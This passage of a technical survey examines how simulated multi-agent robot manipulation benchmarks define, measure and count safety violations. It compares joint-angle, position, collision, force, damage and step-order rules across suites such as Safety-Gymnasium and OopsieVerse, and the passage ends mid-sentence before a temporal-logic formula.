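# Defining and counting safety violations in simulated cooperative multi-agent robot manipulation benchmarks

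## Agents, shared goals and safety costs in simulated manipulation

Simulated benchmarks for cooperative robot manipulation test whether several robot arms or hands, or several controllers sharing one robot, can finish a task together without breaking stated safety rules. Each benchmark has a physics simulator, a set of tasks, and measures of success and danger. Researchers use these benchmarks mainly to compare learning algorithms, since even repeated collisions in simulation incur no repair costs.

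In *ShadowHandOverSafeJoint(Multi-Agent)*, one of Safety-Gymnasium's tasks, two simulated Shadow Hands, which are robot hands built roughly like human ones, face each other, palms up, on fixed bases. An object drops at random over the right hand, which has to catch it and throw it to the left hand, because the hand holding the object can neither touch the other hand nor roll the object across. One joint of the forefinger, which could otherwise swing 20 degrees either way, must stay within 10 degrees of its centre. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* page, limits of this kind are needed because a controller can perform well in simulation and still drive a real hand hard enough to damage it.

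The simulator advances in small increments called time steps. At each one, a controller reads a list of measurements and sends commands to the 20 powered joints of its hand. The mapping from measurements to commands is the policy, usually a neural network, and one run of the task from start to finish is an episode. After every step the simulator also returns a reward, a number that measures progress. In the hand-over task it is

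$$r = \exp\left(-0.2\,(\alpha d_t + d_r)\right),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the object and its goal, $d_r$ is the difference in their orientation, and $\alpha$ is a constant that balances the two. The reward equals 1 when the object sits exactly where it should and shrinks towards zero as it strays. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error so that the total reward grows. Both hands work for the same reward, and in this literature that is what "cooperative" means.

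Each step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost signals danger, and here it is 1 when the forefinger joint is out of range and 0 otherwise.

### Two meanings of "agent"

An agent is a decision-maker with its own policy. In the hand-over task, each hand is an agent that observes its own joints and fingertips, the object and the goal, but not the other hand's joints. This matches the everyday idea of agents as separate robots.

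In Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, a set of robot-arm tasks from *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), an agent may be a whole arm or only part of one. The *Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite Benchmark* code page lists three versions of a task in which a single arm lifts a block, with two agents controlling four dimensions each, four agents controlling two each, or eight agents controlling one each. In a harder task, two arms with 14 joints between them fit a peg into a hole. The joints are divided between two agents with seven each, presumably one agent per arm, or among 14 agents with one each.

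Gu and colleagues justify the finer splits by pointing to modular robots and to arms whose joints can no longer communicate with one another. Similarly, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Isaac Gym* page, every task in its Isaac Gym family can run in a single-agent or a multi-agent setting, so one policy could command both hands. The number of agents is therefore a setting of the experiment, and a reader can infer little from it about how many machines could collide.

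Dividing an arm among more agents changes which rules require cooperation. The agent that controls the restricted forefinger can keep it in range without help. A rule that the gripper must stay clear of the table is also an ordinary rule when one policy controls the whole arm. With eight agents, however, the gripper's height depends on angles that several of them choose, and no single agent can guarantee it. The rule is then a joint constraint, meaning a safety rule whose breach depends on what two or more agents do together ("joint" here means shared and does not refer to the arm's joints). The arm, the table and the danger are the same in both cases, so a 14-agent result on the peg task is evidence about harder coordination, not about a more hazardous scene.

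### The constrained Markov game

The standard model for these tasks is the constrained Markov game. In a constrained Markov decision process, a single agent earns reward and incurs separate costs. The constrained Markov game extends this to several agents acting in one environment. Gu and colleagues described it in 2021, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adopted it almost unchanged.

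| Symbol | Meaning | In the hand-over task |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N} = \{1,\dots,n\}$ | the agents | two hands, $n = 2$ |
| $s_t$ | the state at time step $t$ | positions and speeds of the hands and the object |
| $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)$ | the joint action | 40 joint commands, 20 from each hand |
| $p$, $\rho^0$ | the probabilities of the next state and of the starting state | the simulated physics; the random drop |
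| $R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)$ | the shared reward | closeness of the object to its goal |
| $C_j^i(s_t,a_t^i)$ | the $j$-th safety cost of agent $i$ | 1 when the forefinger joint is out of range |
| $c_j^i$ | the budget for that cost | the most that the expected total may reach |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1 | the weight on later steps relative to earlier ones |

Each agent $i$ chooses its action from its own policy $\pi^i$, and the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the product of these. The objective is to find the policies that earn the most reward in expectation, subject to every cost of every agent staying within its budget:

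$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C_j^i(s_t,a_t^i)\right]\le c_j^i \;\text{ for all } i, j.$$

A joint policy is feasible if it meets all the constraints. The agents share a reward but have separate budgets, so in this formula one agent's unused budget cannot offset another's excess cost. The constraints limit expected cost, so a feasible policy may still break a rule in some episodes. Published results usually give the undiscounted total cost of each episode and compare the average with the budget.

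The cost $C_j^i$ depends on the state and agent $i$'s own action, so other agents affect it only through the states their actions bring about. Gu and colleagues defend this with a traffic example, in which a car that runs a red light may cause no immediate harm to others but creates a jam that leads to hazards later. The model is still in use, though not always in this form. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent's cost depend on the actions of all agents. That seems to be a better fit for two arms that swing into each other within a single step. The choice matters less where the simulator computes cost from the positions reached after the step, because those positions already reflect every agent's action.

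### Why cost stays apart from reward

A designer could instead combine the reward $r$ and the safety cost $c$ into one number by training on $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe $\lambda$ as the price of violating a constraint. But someone has to choose $\lambda$, and that choice can change how policies rank.

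Combining reward and cost into one score can make the ranking of policies depend on the weight given to cost. Figures from Ji and colleagues show this, although for a walking task rather than manipulation. Two agents share the legs of a simulated four-legged robot that must respect a speed limit, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. MAPPO, an algorithm that ignores cost, earned a reward of about 4,260 at a cost of 894. MAPPO-Lagrangian, a version that takes cost into account, earned about 2,423 at a cost of zero. If the score is reward minus weighted cost, MAPPO ranks first when the weight is below roughly 2.05, and MAPPO-Lagrangian ranks first when it is higher. The task does not specify this weight. Reporting reward and cost separately shows that MAPPO's cost was about 36 times the budget.

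The weight given to cost in training is similarly arbitrary. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act from camera images, included a method that subtracts weighted cost from reward. It tested weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the balance between reward and cost varied widely. The method could do very well with the right weight, but finding it took slow manual trial and error.

There is also a mathematical objection to penalties. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem whose best policy no weighted sum of rewards can produce. The same thing can happen in an invented version of the hand-over task, where a hard throw earns a reward of 2 at a cost of 1, a soft throw earns 1 at a cost of 0, and the average cost per episode must not exceed 0.5. The best policy chooses each throw at random half the time,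 for an average reward of 1.5. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the hard throw is worth $2-\lambda$ and the soft one 1. Any weight below 1 yields only hard throws, and any weight above 1 only soft ones. At exactly 1, both throws are worth the same, so the learner has no reason to settle on the right mixture.

For a single agent the damage is limited. In the invented case, adding the allowance of $0.5\lambda$ back to the value of the penalised problem at $\lambda = 1$ gives 1.5, the same value as the constrained problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this equality holds for single agents with a sufficiently general class of policies. This result supports algorithms that adjust the weight during training, raising it while cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when cost is below it.

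Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a constrained cooperative learning problem and its penalty-based dual can have different optimal values. They attribute this gap to agents choosing their actions independently. For example, two hands may do best by both moving fast half the time and both moving slowly the other half. If each tosses its own coin to choose a speed, their speeds will differ half the time. The result depends on how the team is set up. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the two values are equal for a different cooperative formulation, in a proof that relies on a convex space of policies. For independent agents, however, even a well-chosen penalty may not reproduce the constrained problem.

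*ROSARL* (2023) argues against specifying a cost function as well as a reward, because the cost function can be just as hard to specify. The paper derives a penalty for unsafe states that makes a learner minimise its chance of reaching them, and it reports better results than existing methods. This is a serious alternative for training, but a benchmark still needs a separate record of cost, because someone must decide which states are unsafe and check how often a policy enters them. Keeping cost separate also does not commit anyone to a particular training method. MAPPO-Lagrangian, for example, trains on a weighted combination of reward and cost, although the simulator reports them separately.

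The convention took hold after *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's main formalism and introduced Safety Gym, a set of test environments. Recent work still follows it. *CRAX* (2026), for example, has separate reward and cost signals, mostly binary costs, and a budget that users can tighten or loosen to change the difficulty.

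### The main multi-agent suites

Three suites supply most of the multi-agent manipulation tasks considered here. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, from a paper that Gu and colleagues first posted in October 2021, adds safety costs to lifting, stacking and peg-in-hole tasks with Franka arms. Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym runs on graphics processors and is almost ten times as fast as Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, by the estimate in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Its code repository dates from January 2022, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and it is part of the work published in the journal article *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, 2023). Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in October 2023, includes two-handed throwing and catching, as well as drawer-closing and pick-and-place tasks for FreightFranka,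 a mobile base with an arm.

These suites are not independent. Yaodong Yang of Peking University co-wrote all three papers, and the second and third suites both include a two-hand pass with one restricted finger. Where the suites agree on how to write a cost, that reflects the views of one circle of researchers more than independent agreement across the field. The manipulation tasks have also been used less than one would expect from how many there are. The multi-agent comparison in the main text of the Safety-Gymnasium paper uses only eight speed-limit tasks for walking, running and swimming robots.

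A benchmark of this kind must specify what is forbidden, what is counted and which agent incurs the cost. In the hand-over task, the forefinger angle must not go beyond 10 degrees. The cost counts time steps, so a finger that is out of range for a total of 50 steps adds 50, whether it strayed once or many times. The constrained Markov game assigns every cost to an agent, but the published formula for this cost has no agent index, so it is harder to tell which agent incurs it.

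## Rules on position and joint angle in the multi-agent benchmarks

The forefinger limit in the hand-over task is typical of the rules in the three suites. In each manipulation task below, the simulator compares a position or an angle with a fixed threshold at every time step. The cost is 1 if the value is on the forbidden side of the threshold and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Cost is 1 when | Harm it stands for |
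|---|---|---|
| Robosuite Lift and Stack | $\lvert z_{\text{gripper}} - z_{\text{table}}\rvert \le 0.02$ m | the gripper hits the table |
| Robosuite TwoArmPegInHole | $d_{\parallel} \le -0.11$ m | the peg runs into the area around the hole |
| Isaac Gym hand tasks | $\lvert q\rvert \ge 0.1$ | a finger moves too far |
| Safety-Gymnasium Safe Joint | $\theta_4 \notin [-10^\circ, 10^\circ]$ | excessive control damages the hand |
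| Safety-Gymnasium Safe Finger | $\theta_2 \notin [22.5^\circ, 67.5^\circ]$ or $\theta_3 \notin [22.5^\circ, 67.5^\circ]$ or $\theta_4 \notin [-10^\circ, 10^\circ]$ | the same |
| FreightFranka drawer-closing | $x \in [-0.25, 0.25]$ and $y \in [-0.5, 0.5]$ | the base hits the cabinet |
| FreightFranka pick-and-place | $x \in [-0.2, 0.3]$ and $y \in [-0.6, 0]$ | the base hits a platform |

Here $z$ is a height, $d_{\parallel}$ is the distance between the peg and the centre of the hole along one line, $q$ is the motion value of one finger, $\theta_k$ is the angle of the forefinger's joint $k$, and $(x, y)$ is the position of a mobile robot's base on the floor.

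### Gripper height and peg depth

In Lift, the agents grasp a block and raise it off the table. In Stack, they set one block on another. For both tasks, Gu and colleagues require the gripper to stay a certain distance from the table and not touch it. They give 2 cm as an example but do not derive it from what a gripper or a table can withstand.

The formula contains only heights, so it assigns a cost of 1 to a gripper 1 cm above table level even if the gripper is in free air beyond the table's edge. If an elbow strikes the table while the gripper is high enough, the cost is 0. Because the formula takes an absolute value, the cost is also 0 when the gripper reaches down past the edge to more than 2 cm below table level, even if it scrapes along the table's side. Speed does not affect the cost, so a slow approach and a slam receive the same cost per step.

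The margin can also conflict with the task, since the block starts on the table. If the block is a 4 cm cube, its centre is 2 cm above the table, so a gripper that closed around the centre would be exactly at the limit. A policy could avoid the cost by gripping the block higher, depending on which point of the gripper the simulator tracks. Some of the cost in Lift may therefore reflect where the gripper closes on the block and have little to do with the risk of an impact.

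In the peg task, the description in words is broader than the formula. Gu and colleagues write that the peg must not touch, or come too close to, the areas around the hole that they colour red. They add on the project website that the cost applies when the peg is not in the right location or at the right angle. The formula leaves out angle and includes only one component of location. A negative value presumably means that the peg has passed the centre of the hole, in which case the threshold is reached when one or both arms have pushed the peg 11 cm too far.

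A peg that enters at a slant can jam in the mouth of the hole while the two arms push against each other. This could easily break real hardware, yet the cost is zero unless the parallel distance has also reached −0.11 m. Conversely, the cost can be 1 when the peg is well off to one side of the hole and touching nothing, because the parallel distance does not measure sideways offset. A formula that included the sideways offset and the angle would be closer to the rule the makers describe.

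### Finger angles

The Isaac Gym version of the hand-over restricts the fourth finger of the first hand. According to Zhu and colleagues, the cost is 1 when that finger's motion value reaches 0.1 in either direction. This limit is about 5.7 degrees if the value is an angle in radians, the usual unit for joint angles in physics simulators, but would be only 2 degrees on a scale where 1 stood for a full swing of 20 degrees.

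Safety-Gymnasium's Safe Joint rule allows 10 degrees either way. If the Isaac Gym value is in radians, a joint at 8 degrees (about 0.14 radians) violates the Isaac Gym rule but not the Safety-Gymnasium one. A finger that stayed there for 100 steps would accumulate a cost of 100 in Isaac Gym and zero in Safety-Gymnasium. Both tasks are versions of the same two-handed pass, so a reader comparing costs across the suites could mistake a difference between rules for a difference between policies. Safety-Gymnasium restricts the forefinger, and Isaac Gym may restrict a different finger.

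Safety-Gymnasium's *ShadowHandOverSafeFinger(Multi-Agent)* adds limits on two more joints of the forefinger. Joints 2 and 3 can physically turn from 0 to 90 degrees but must stay between 22.5 and 67.5. Like the limit on joint 4, this leaves the middle half of the physical range. If all three angles were spread evenly and independently over their ranges, the finger would meet the single Safe Joint limit half the time and all three Safe Finger limits an eighth of the time.

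Because the Safe Finger formula joins its conditions with "or", the cost is 1 whether one joint is out of range or three. During learning, a policy that corrects two of three breaches therefore doesn't reduce its cost, and one that already has a joint out of range incurs no extra cost by moving the other two out of range. The limits on joints 2 and 3 also rule out some ordinary postures. At 0 degrees, these joints are at one end of their physical range, where a finger would normally be straight. A hand that opened fully to catch the object would therefore incur a cost of 1 at every step, although a straight finger poses no obvious danger.

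Safety-Gymnasium bases the joint limit on the real-world characteristics of the Shadow Hand but does not link 10 degrees to any measurement of wear or breakage. A threshold inside the joint's physical range is practical because a policy could hardly ever break a rule set at the joint's mechanical stop. The 10-degree rule is best read as a safety margin, and any harm would occur somewhere beyond it.

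The rule assigns the same cost to every angle beyond the threshold, whether 10.1 degrees or 20. A hypothetical policy that rests the forefinger at 10.1 degrees for 50 steps therefore has a cost of 50. Another that throws the finger against its stop at 20 degrees five times, for one step each, has a cost of only 5, although it seems much more likely to damage a hand. If the cost at each step were instead the number of degrees beyond the threshold, the totals would be 5 and 50, respectively. Even that cost would not measure how hard the finger hit the stop.

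### Forbidden areas of the floor

The rules for FreightFranka, the mobile base with an arm, restrict where the base may stand. In Safety-Gymnasium's *FreightFrankaCloseDrawer*, the robot must close a drawer either from a distance or from the cabinet's side. The forbidden area is a 0.5 by 1 rectangle, presumably in metres. *FreightFrankaCloseDrawer(Multi-Agent)* keeps this rectangle and divides control of the robot between two agents. One drives and turns the base, and the other controls the arm's seven joints and the gripper's two fingers.

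In Safety-Gymnasium's *FreightFrankaPickAndPlace(Multi-Agent)*, the robot moves an object from a low platform to a higher one. It should go around the platforms, not between them, so a forbidden rectangle of 0.5 by 0.6 covers the direct route. The general rationale for the FreightFranka tasks is that they draw on automated warehouses, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* page. The documentation does not specify which accident the rectangles should prevent, but it is probably a collision between the base and the furniture.

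Both rules track only the base's reference point, so part of the base can overlap the rectangle while that point is outside. Making the rectangle larger can allow for this, but the documentation does not mention doing so. Neither rule covers the arm, which can strike the cabinet or slam the drawer without adding cost. Slamming does not lower the reward either, because the reward formula includes how far the drawer is open but not how fast it moves. In the pick-and-place task, the arm can swing the object through the forbidden space without adding cost as long as the base stays out. Dropping the object lowers the reward but adds no cost.

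Still, these rectangles are more plausible as safety rules than the finger limits, because warehouse operators do bar robots from certain areas, such as those where people walk. An operator enforcing such a rule needs to know the position of the robot's base, which the formula measures almost directly. The rectangle is only a rough proxy if the aim is to prevent collisions with the cabinet.

### The case for simple thresholds

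Checking a position or an angle against a threshold takes almost no computation, because the simulator already holds the value and the rule adds only one or a few comparisons per step. This matters for suites that run many copies of a task in parallel on graphics processors. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that graphics memory is generally too small for the Isaac Gym suite. A joint limit requires no extra data in that memory.

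The rules are also exact, so two laboratories that record the same forefinger angle will agree on whether it breaks the 10-degree limit. A researcher who saved the angles from a trained policy could later score them under the other suite's limit, or under a graded cost, without rerunning the simulator. Results under rules on contact force are harder to reproduce, because simulated forces depend more heavily on the physics engine's settings.

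The third advantage is that agents can learn to obey such rules. In Safety-Gymnasium's hand-over task, an agent that observes its own joints can link a cost to the joint angle that caused it and to its own earlier commands. It does not observe the other hand, so a rule on the gap between the hands would be much harder to learn.

The strongest defence of these limits is that researchers use the benchmarks to test whether an algorithm can earn reward while respecting a stated limit. The limit has to be the same for every algorithm and conflict with the reward often enough to make the problem difficult, but it does not have to mark the point where damage begins. The pick-and-place rectangle creates such a conflict because taking the direct route between the platforms would break the rule. On this view, it does not matter whether 10 degrees is really dangerous.

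### The objection that the rules measure a proxy

Robots and objects break because of force, impact and strain. None of the seven formulas includes these quantities, so each is only a proxy for the risk of damage. A straight finger gets a cost of 1 even if it is harmless, and a jammed peg gets a cost of 0 even if it is about to snap.

Collisions between hands are the clearest example of a hazard that a joint-angle cost misses. In Safety-Gymnasium's *ShadowHandCatchOver2UnderarmSafeFinger(Multi-Agent)*, one hand throws an object to the other and both bases can move, so the hands can meet in more ways than in the ordinary hand-over, where the bases are fixed. Each agent sends 26 commands: 20 for the joints, three to shift the base and three to turn it. The cost is still the Safe Finger formula, so the hands could crash into each other at full speed and the cost would be zero as long as the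 restricted joints stayed in range.

The hand tasks omit a force limit even though their observations already include the force at every joint and the force and torque at each fingertip. If the concern is that excessive control damages hands, these readings seem more directly related to that risk than the angle of one finger. The suite's designers also knew how to penalize contact, since wheeled robots in the navigation tasks that Ji and colleagues describe incur a cost for touching a pillar or displacing a vase. A force limit would have its own difficulties, beginning with the choice of threshold.

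Training may make the cost a worse proxy for danger, because a learner reduces whatever the cost measures. In the hand-over task, a policy might keep the forefinger in range by taking the force of the catch on the other fingers, which have no such limits. This example is a guess, but the behaviour would not be detectable from the cost record.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover every form of constraint, and they give human-centred safety in collaboration between people and AI as an example. But the gap extends beyond safety around people, because the hand tasks also have no rule against one hand hitting the other.

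The defence and the objection mostly concern different claims. A low cost on Safe Joint is sound evidence that an algorithm can keep an observable angle within a stated range while it learns to throw and catch, but weak evidence that the hand-over would be safe for the hands. The result may be narrow even as a comparison of algorithms, because one that handles a limit on a visible angle well may do worse with contact, where the danger appears suddenly and depends on something the agent cannot observe. Results under the angle rules cannot show whether the algorithms would rank the same way with contact, so that would need to be tested.

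### Which rules concern interaction between agents

A rule concerns interaction if it constrains the agents jointly, meaning that no single agent can guarantee compliance regardless of what the others do.

The peg rule is the only one that an arm can clearly break because a separate arm moved. The distance between peg and hole depends on both arms, so an arm can break the rule while holding still. An agent can also break the Lift and Stack rule through another agent's actions, but only because several agents share one arm.

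The finger rules nearly pass. The agent that commands the restricted joint can usually keep it in range on its own. Its partner could affect the joint only indirectly, by throwing hard enough to push the catcher's forefinger past its limit. This would require the restricted finger to be on the catching hand, but in the Isaac Gym version it is on the first hand, which throws.

In the FreightFranka tasks, the agent that drives the base almost completely controls the cost. The arm can affect the cost only by pushing the base, through contact or its own motion. The two agents still have to coordinate to earn the reward, since the arm must reach further when the base stays outside the rectangle. If the arm's agent fails to adapt, the drawer stays open, but no safety rule is broken.

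This result is odd for a field whose main argument is that safety in groups is a distinct problem. Gu and colleagues argue that agents can create hazards together even when each is safe on its own, and give the example of two cars entering an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. The closest equivalent in manipulation would be two arms reaching into the same space. Of the seven rules, only the peg rule covers a hazard like this, and it does so through a single distance. On the finger tasks, a designer could give each hand its own single-agent safety method and expect it to handle the constraint, apart from the effects of a bad throw. To reproduce the junction problem with the two moving hands, the designer would need to add a cost on the gap between them, and each agent would probably need to observe the other hand's position.

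## Rules on collision, force, damage and the order of steps

A rule against two robot hands colliding could limit the gap between them, or it could cover contact, the force of contact or the resulting damage. The manipulation rules in the three multi-agent suites cover none of the last three. Newer benchmarks do, and some also restrict the order in which a robot carries out the steps of a task. Most of these benchmarks use a single arm, and in the one two-arm example below, a single policy controls both arms. A designer could apply their definitions to several agents, but some would need changes.

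### Collision

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBimanual*, examined 1,320 demonstrations of 65 tasks from seven two-arm benchmarks and found that five categories covered more than 96% of the unsafe interactions. They then tested policies on eight tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated two-arm benchmark, and reported the share of episodes with at least one such interaction.

| Category | Example | How the simulator detects it |
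|---|---|---|
| Object against object | two bottles knock together as the arms carry them | collision monitoring |
| Gripper against gripper | the grippers hit each other | collision monitoring |
| Gripper poking an object | a fingertip scratches a block while trying to grasp it | unintended surface contact during grasping |
| Misaligned objects | a bottle tilts to pour but is not over the cup | two marked points are more than 3 cm apart, measured at right angles to the alignment axis |
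| Grippers tearing an object | both grippers hold one object and move apart | the distance between the gripper tips changes by more than 4 cm while they hold a rigid object |

A physics engine detects contacts because it has to stop solid bodies from passing through one another. For a collision rule, the designer also has to label the bodies and list which pairs must not touch. The misalignment and tearing rules need only positions, so they resemble the thresholds in the multi-agent suites.

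A rule based only on contact counts a light brush between two bottles the same as a smash. The list also has no category for collisions between forearms, although two arms that reach across each other can collide well behind the grippers.

A task may require contact between objects. In one of the eight RoboTwin tasks, the robot has to stack a black cube on a red one, and a monitor that flagged every contact would mark every correct stack as unsafe. Deng and colleagues count an episode as a success only if nothing unsafe happens in it. Some of their stacking episodes succeed, so their monitor must exempt this contact in some way. Their definitions don't include the exemption, so another laboratory would have to guess it.

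Poking is even harder to reproduce, because its definition relies on the word "unintended" and gives no threshold. This matters because poking may be the most common of the five problems. Deng and colleagues guide their policies with one graded cost per category, and in a small test they removed these costs one at a time. Removing the cost for poking raised the share of dangerous episodes from 19.8% to 37.5%, by far the largest increase, although they call collisions between objects the most important category.

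The steering costs differ from the detection rules. For the grippers, the steering cost is the negative of the distance between their tips, so it keeps falling as they move apart and has no violation threshold. For pouring, the steering cost includes the height of the bottle above the cup, but the detection rule covers only sideways distance. A bottle held 30 cm directly above the cup therefore passes even if the water splashes out, and one held 4 cm off centre fails even over a wide bowl.

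### Peak force and accumulated force

A force limit distinguishes light contact from hard collisions, but benchmarks differ in which force they limit. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, two existing benchmarks for single-arm robots. One check limits the contact force at any time step to 200 newtons (N). *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) instead limits the sum of the forces from the robot's collisions over a subtask. Its robot is a Fetch, a mobile base with one arm, and a subtask fails when the sum exceeds 5,000 N for picking up an object, 7,500 N for placing one, or 10,000 N for opening or closing a door or drawer.

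If $F_t$ is the contact force at step $t$ and the subtask lasts $T$ steps, the two rules for picking up an object are

$$\max_{t} F_t \le 200 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t \le 5{,}000.$$

Suppose one robot strikes a shelf with 1,000 N for a single step and another leans on it with 30 N for ten seconds. Shukla and colleagues send commands 20 times a second, so if the simulator adds one force reading per command, the lean lasts 200 steps.

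| | Hard blow | Long light press |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 1,000 N for 1 step | 30 N for 200 steps |
| Peak | 1,000 N | 30 N |
| Accumulated | 1,000 N | 6,000 N |
| Peak limit of 200 N | broken | kept |
| Accumulated limit of 5,000 N | kept | broken |

A limit on peak force and a limit on accumulated force can give opposite results for the same robot. No conversion factor can reconcile them, because the sum over a single contact of $T$ steps can be anything from the peak itself to $T$ times the peak. A robot that stays under the 200 N peak limit for 200 steps could accumulate up to 40,000 N, eight times the 5,000 N accumulated limit for picking. A robot that meets the accumulated limit could have struck something with 5,000 N, 25 times the peak limit.

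This difference is easy to miss because the unit is the same. A sum of forces over time steps is a measure of force multiplied by time, but it also depends on how often the simulator takes a reading. The same light press would accumulate 12,000 N at 40 readings per second, but only 3,000 N at 10 readings per second, which would pass. Multiplying the sum by the length of a step removes this dependence. The limit of 5,000 N at 20 readings per second then becomes an impulse of 250 newton-seconds.

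The peak rule also depends on how the simulator handles contact. Fan and colleagues warn that the physics engine MuJoCo resolves contact once per step and so smooths out brief, violent impacts. If an engine spread a 1,000 N blow over ten times its true duration, it would record about 100 N, and the rule would not count the blow as a violation.

Most breaches of the peak force limit are brief. In episodes with a breach, Fan and colleagues found that the longest run above the limit typically lasted one control step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365. A limit on accumulated force is poorly suited to catching such breaches, since a one-step contact would have to exceed 5,000 N to break it on its own.

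Neither number comes from tests on the objects in the scene. The 200 N ceiling comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. The simulated scenes contain no people, and Fan and colleagues call the ceiling a proxy. Shukla and colleagues also retested their policies with an accumulated limit of 1,400 N, and performance fell by 5 to 20% depending on the subtask. They describe this limit as an industry safety standard and cite a 2003 paper on limiting forces at crushing points, but a crushing-point limit presumably applies to the force at one moment, not to a sum over a subtask. Under the 1,400 N limit, the 1,000 N blow still passes, while the 30 N press fails after less than two and a half seconds.

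As Fan and colleagues point out, a yes-or-no verdict on peak force also treats 201 N and 500 N alike. They therefore add a severity score, which for this rule is the excess over 200 N, divided by 200 N and capped at 1. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 500 N scores 1. The score distinguishes slight violations from large ones, but the cap gives every contact of 400 N or more the same score.

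### Damage

The same force can shatter a wineglass but leave a box of crackers intact, so *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot and each object a health value that starts at 100 and falls towards 0. The benchmark has 32 household tasks in two simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. The damage model can track any number of arms, but the policies that Balaji and colleagues trained by imitation control only one gripper.

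For mechanical damage, the simulator has to supply every contact force on each part of an object, along with the acceleration of that part. The model splits each force into a component along the direction of acceleration, which stands for impact, and a component at right angles to it, which stands for steady squeezing or pushing. It adds up the sizes of the components over all contacts to get $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$. The health lost in one step is then

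$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force, $E$ is the load it can bear unharmed, and $\Lambda$ is the rate of damage beyond that load. An object's health is that of its most damaged part.

An object likewise loses health in proportion to how far its temperature is outside a safe range, or to how many particles of simulated liquid touch it beyond a tolerated number. Only OmniGibson simulates the temperatures and fluids this requires, so the RoboCasa tasks have only mechanical damage. The following cases use the parameters that Balaji and colleagues publish.

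| Object | Exposure | Unharmed up to | Health lost per step | Steps to zero health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | impact of 16 N | 15 N | 100 | 1 |
| Object with default settings | impact of 60 N | 30 N | 3 | 34 |
| Robot | temperature of 45 °C | 40 °C | 5 | 20 |
| Laptop | 24 liquid particles | 20 particles | 20 | 5 |

Unlike a list of forbidden contacts, this approach doesn't require the designer to foresee which bodies will collide. If the robot knocks a glass off a shelf, the glass loses health when it hits the floor, even though the robot is no longer touching it. The signal also fits the constrained framework, and Balaji and colleagues show how to use the damage per step as the cost and a maximum loss of health as the budget.

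For fragile objects, however, the health scale is close to a simple force limit. A wineglass is undamaged by an impact of 15 N and destroyed by one of 16 N. If the cost is the raw damage, as in the published formula, it can also far exceed 100. An impact of 60 N on the wineglass gives a cost of 4,500, while a laptop that slowly gets wet until its health reaches zero gives a cost of about 100. A budget in these units would therefore mostly limit impacts on glass.

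The split by direction can also give odd results. Suppose a gripper holds the wineglass with 10 N on each side. While the glass accelerates upwards, the squeeze is at right angles to its motion, so with the wineglass's values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the load is $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ N and does no harm. If the arm then starts to move the glass sideways, along the line of the squeeze, the same 20 N counts as impact. The load becomes 20 N, the loss is 500, and the glass is destroyed in one step, although the grip has not tightened.

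Balaji and colleagues set the parameters by hand and acknowledge that the model only approximates real damage. In their table, a wine bottle can take 50 N before it is damaged but a beer bottle only 15 N, the same as a wineglass, which is hard to justify from the objects themselves. They argue that the signal only has to separate careful behaviour from careless behaviour. It seems to do so, since policies trained with it finished more tasks without damage in simulation and, in a small test, on a physical arm. These results are good evidence that the signal is useful for training, but they do not show that a loss of 20 points means the same for a laptop as for a table.

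### The order of steps

Some actions are dangerous only at the wrong time. For example, lifting a jar before closing it may spill the contents. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes rules about such actions. It has 200 household tasks, in six families, for a single Franka arm.

| Family | Tasks | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 55 | never drop or topple anything; in 26 of the tasks, never spill the liquid |
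| Cabinet | 35 | never drop or topple the target or the obstacle in the drawer's path |
| Stack | 28 | never drop or topple anything while unstacking |
| Lid | 30 | keep the container on the table until its lid is on; never drop it |
| Jar | 26 | keep the jar on the table until it is closed; never drop or tip it |
| Dusty | 26 | never touch or drop the food |

Only Lid and Jar have a safety rule about the order of steps. In the Dusty tasks, the robot must also clean a container before pouring food into it, but Peng and colleagues made that order part of the goal. A robot that pours food into the dirty container therefore fails the task without breaking a safety rule.

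The rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. The version here applies to sequences that end, as episodes do. For the jar, the formula is

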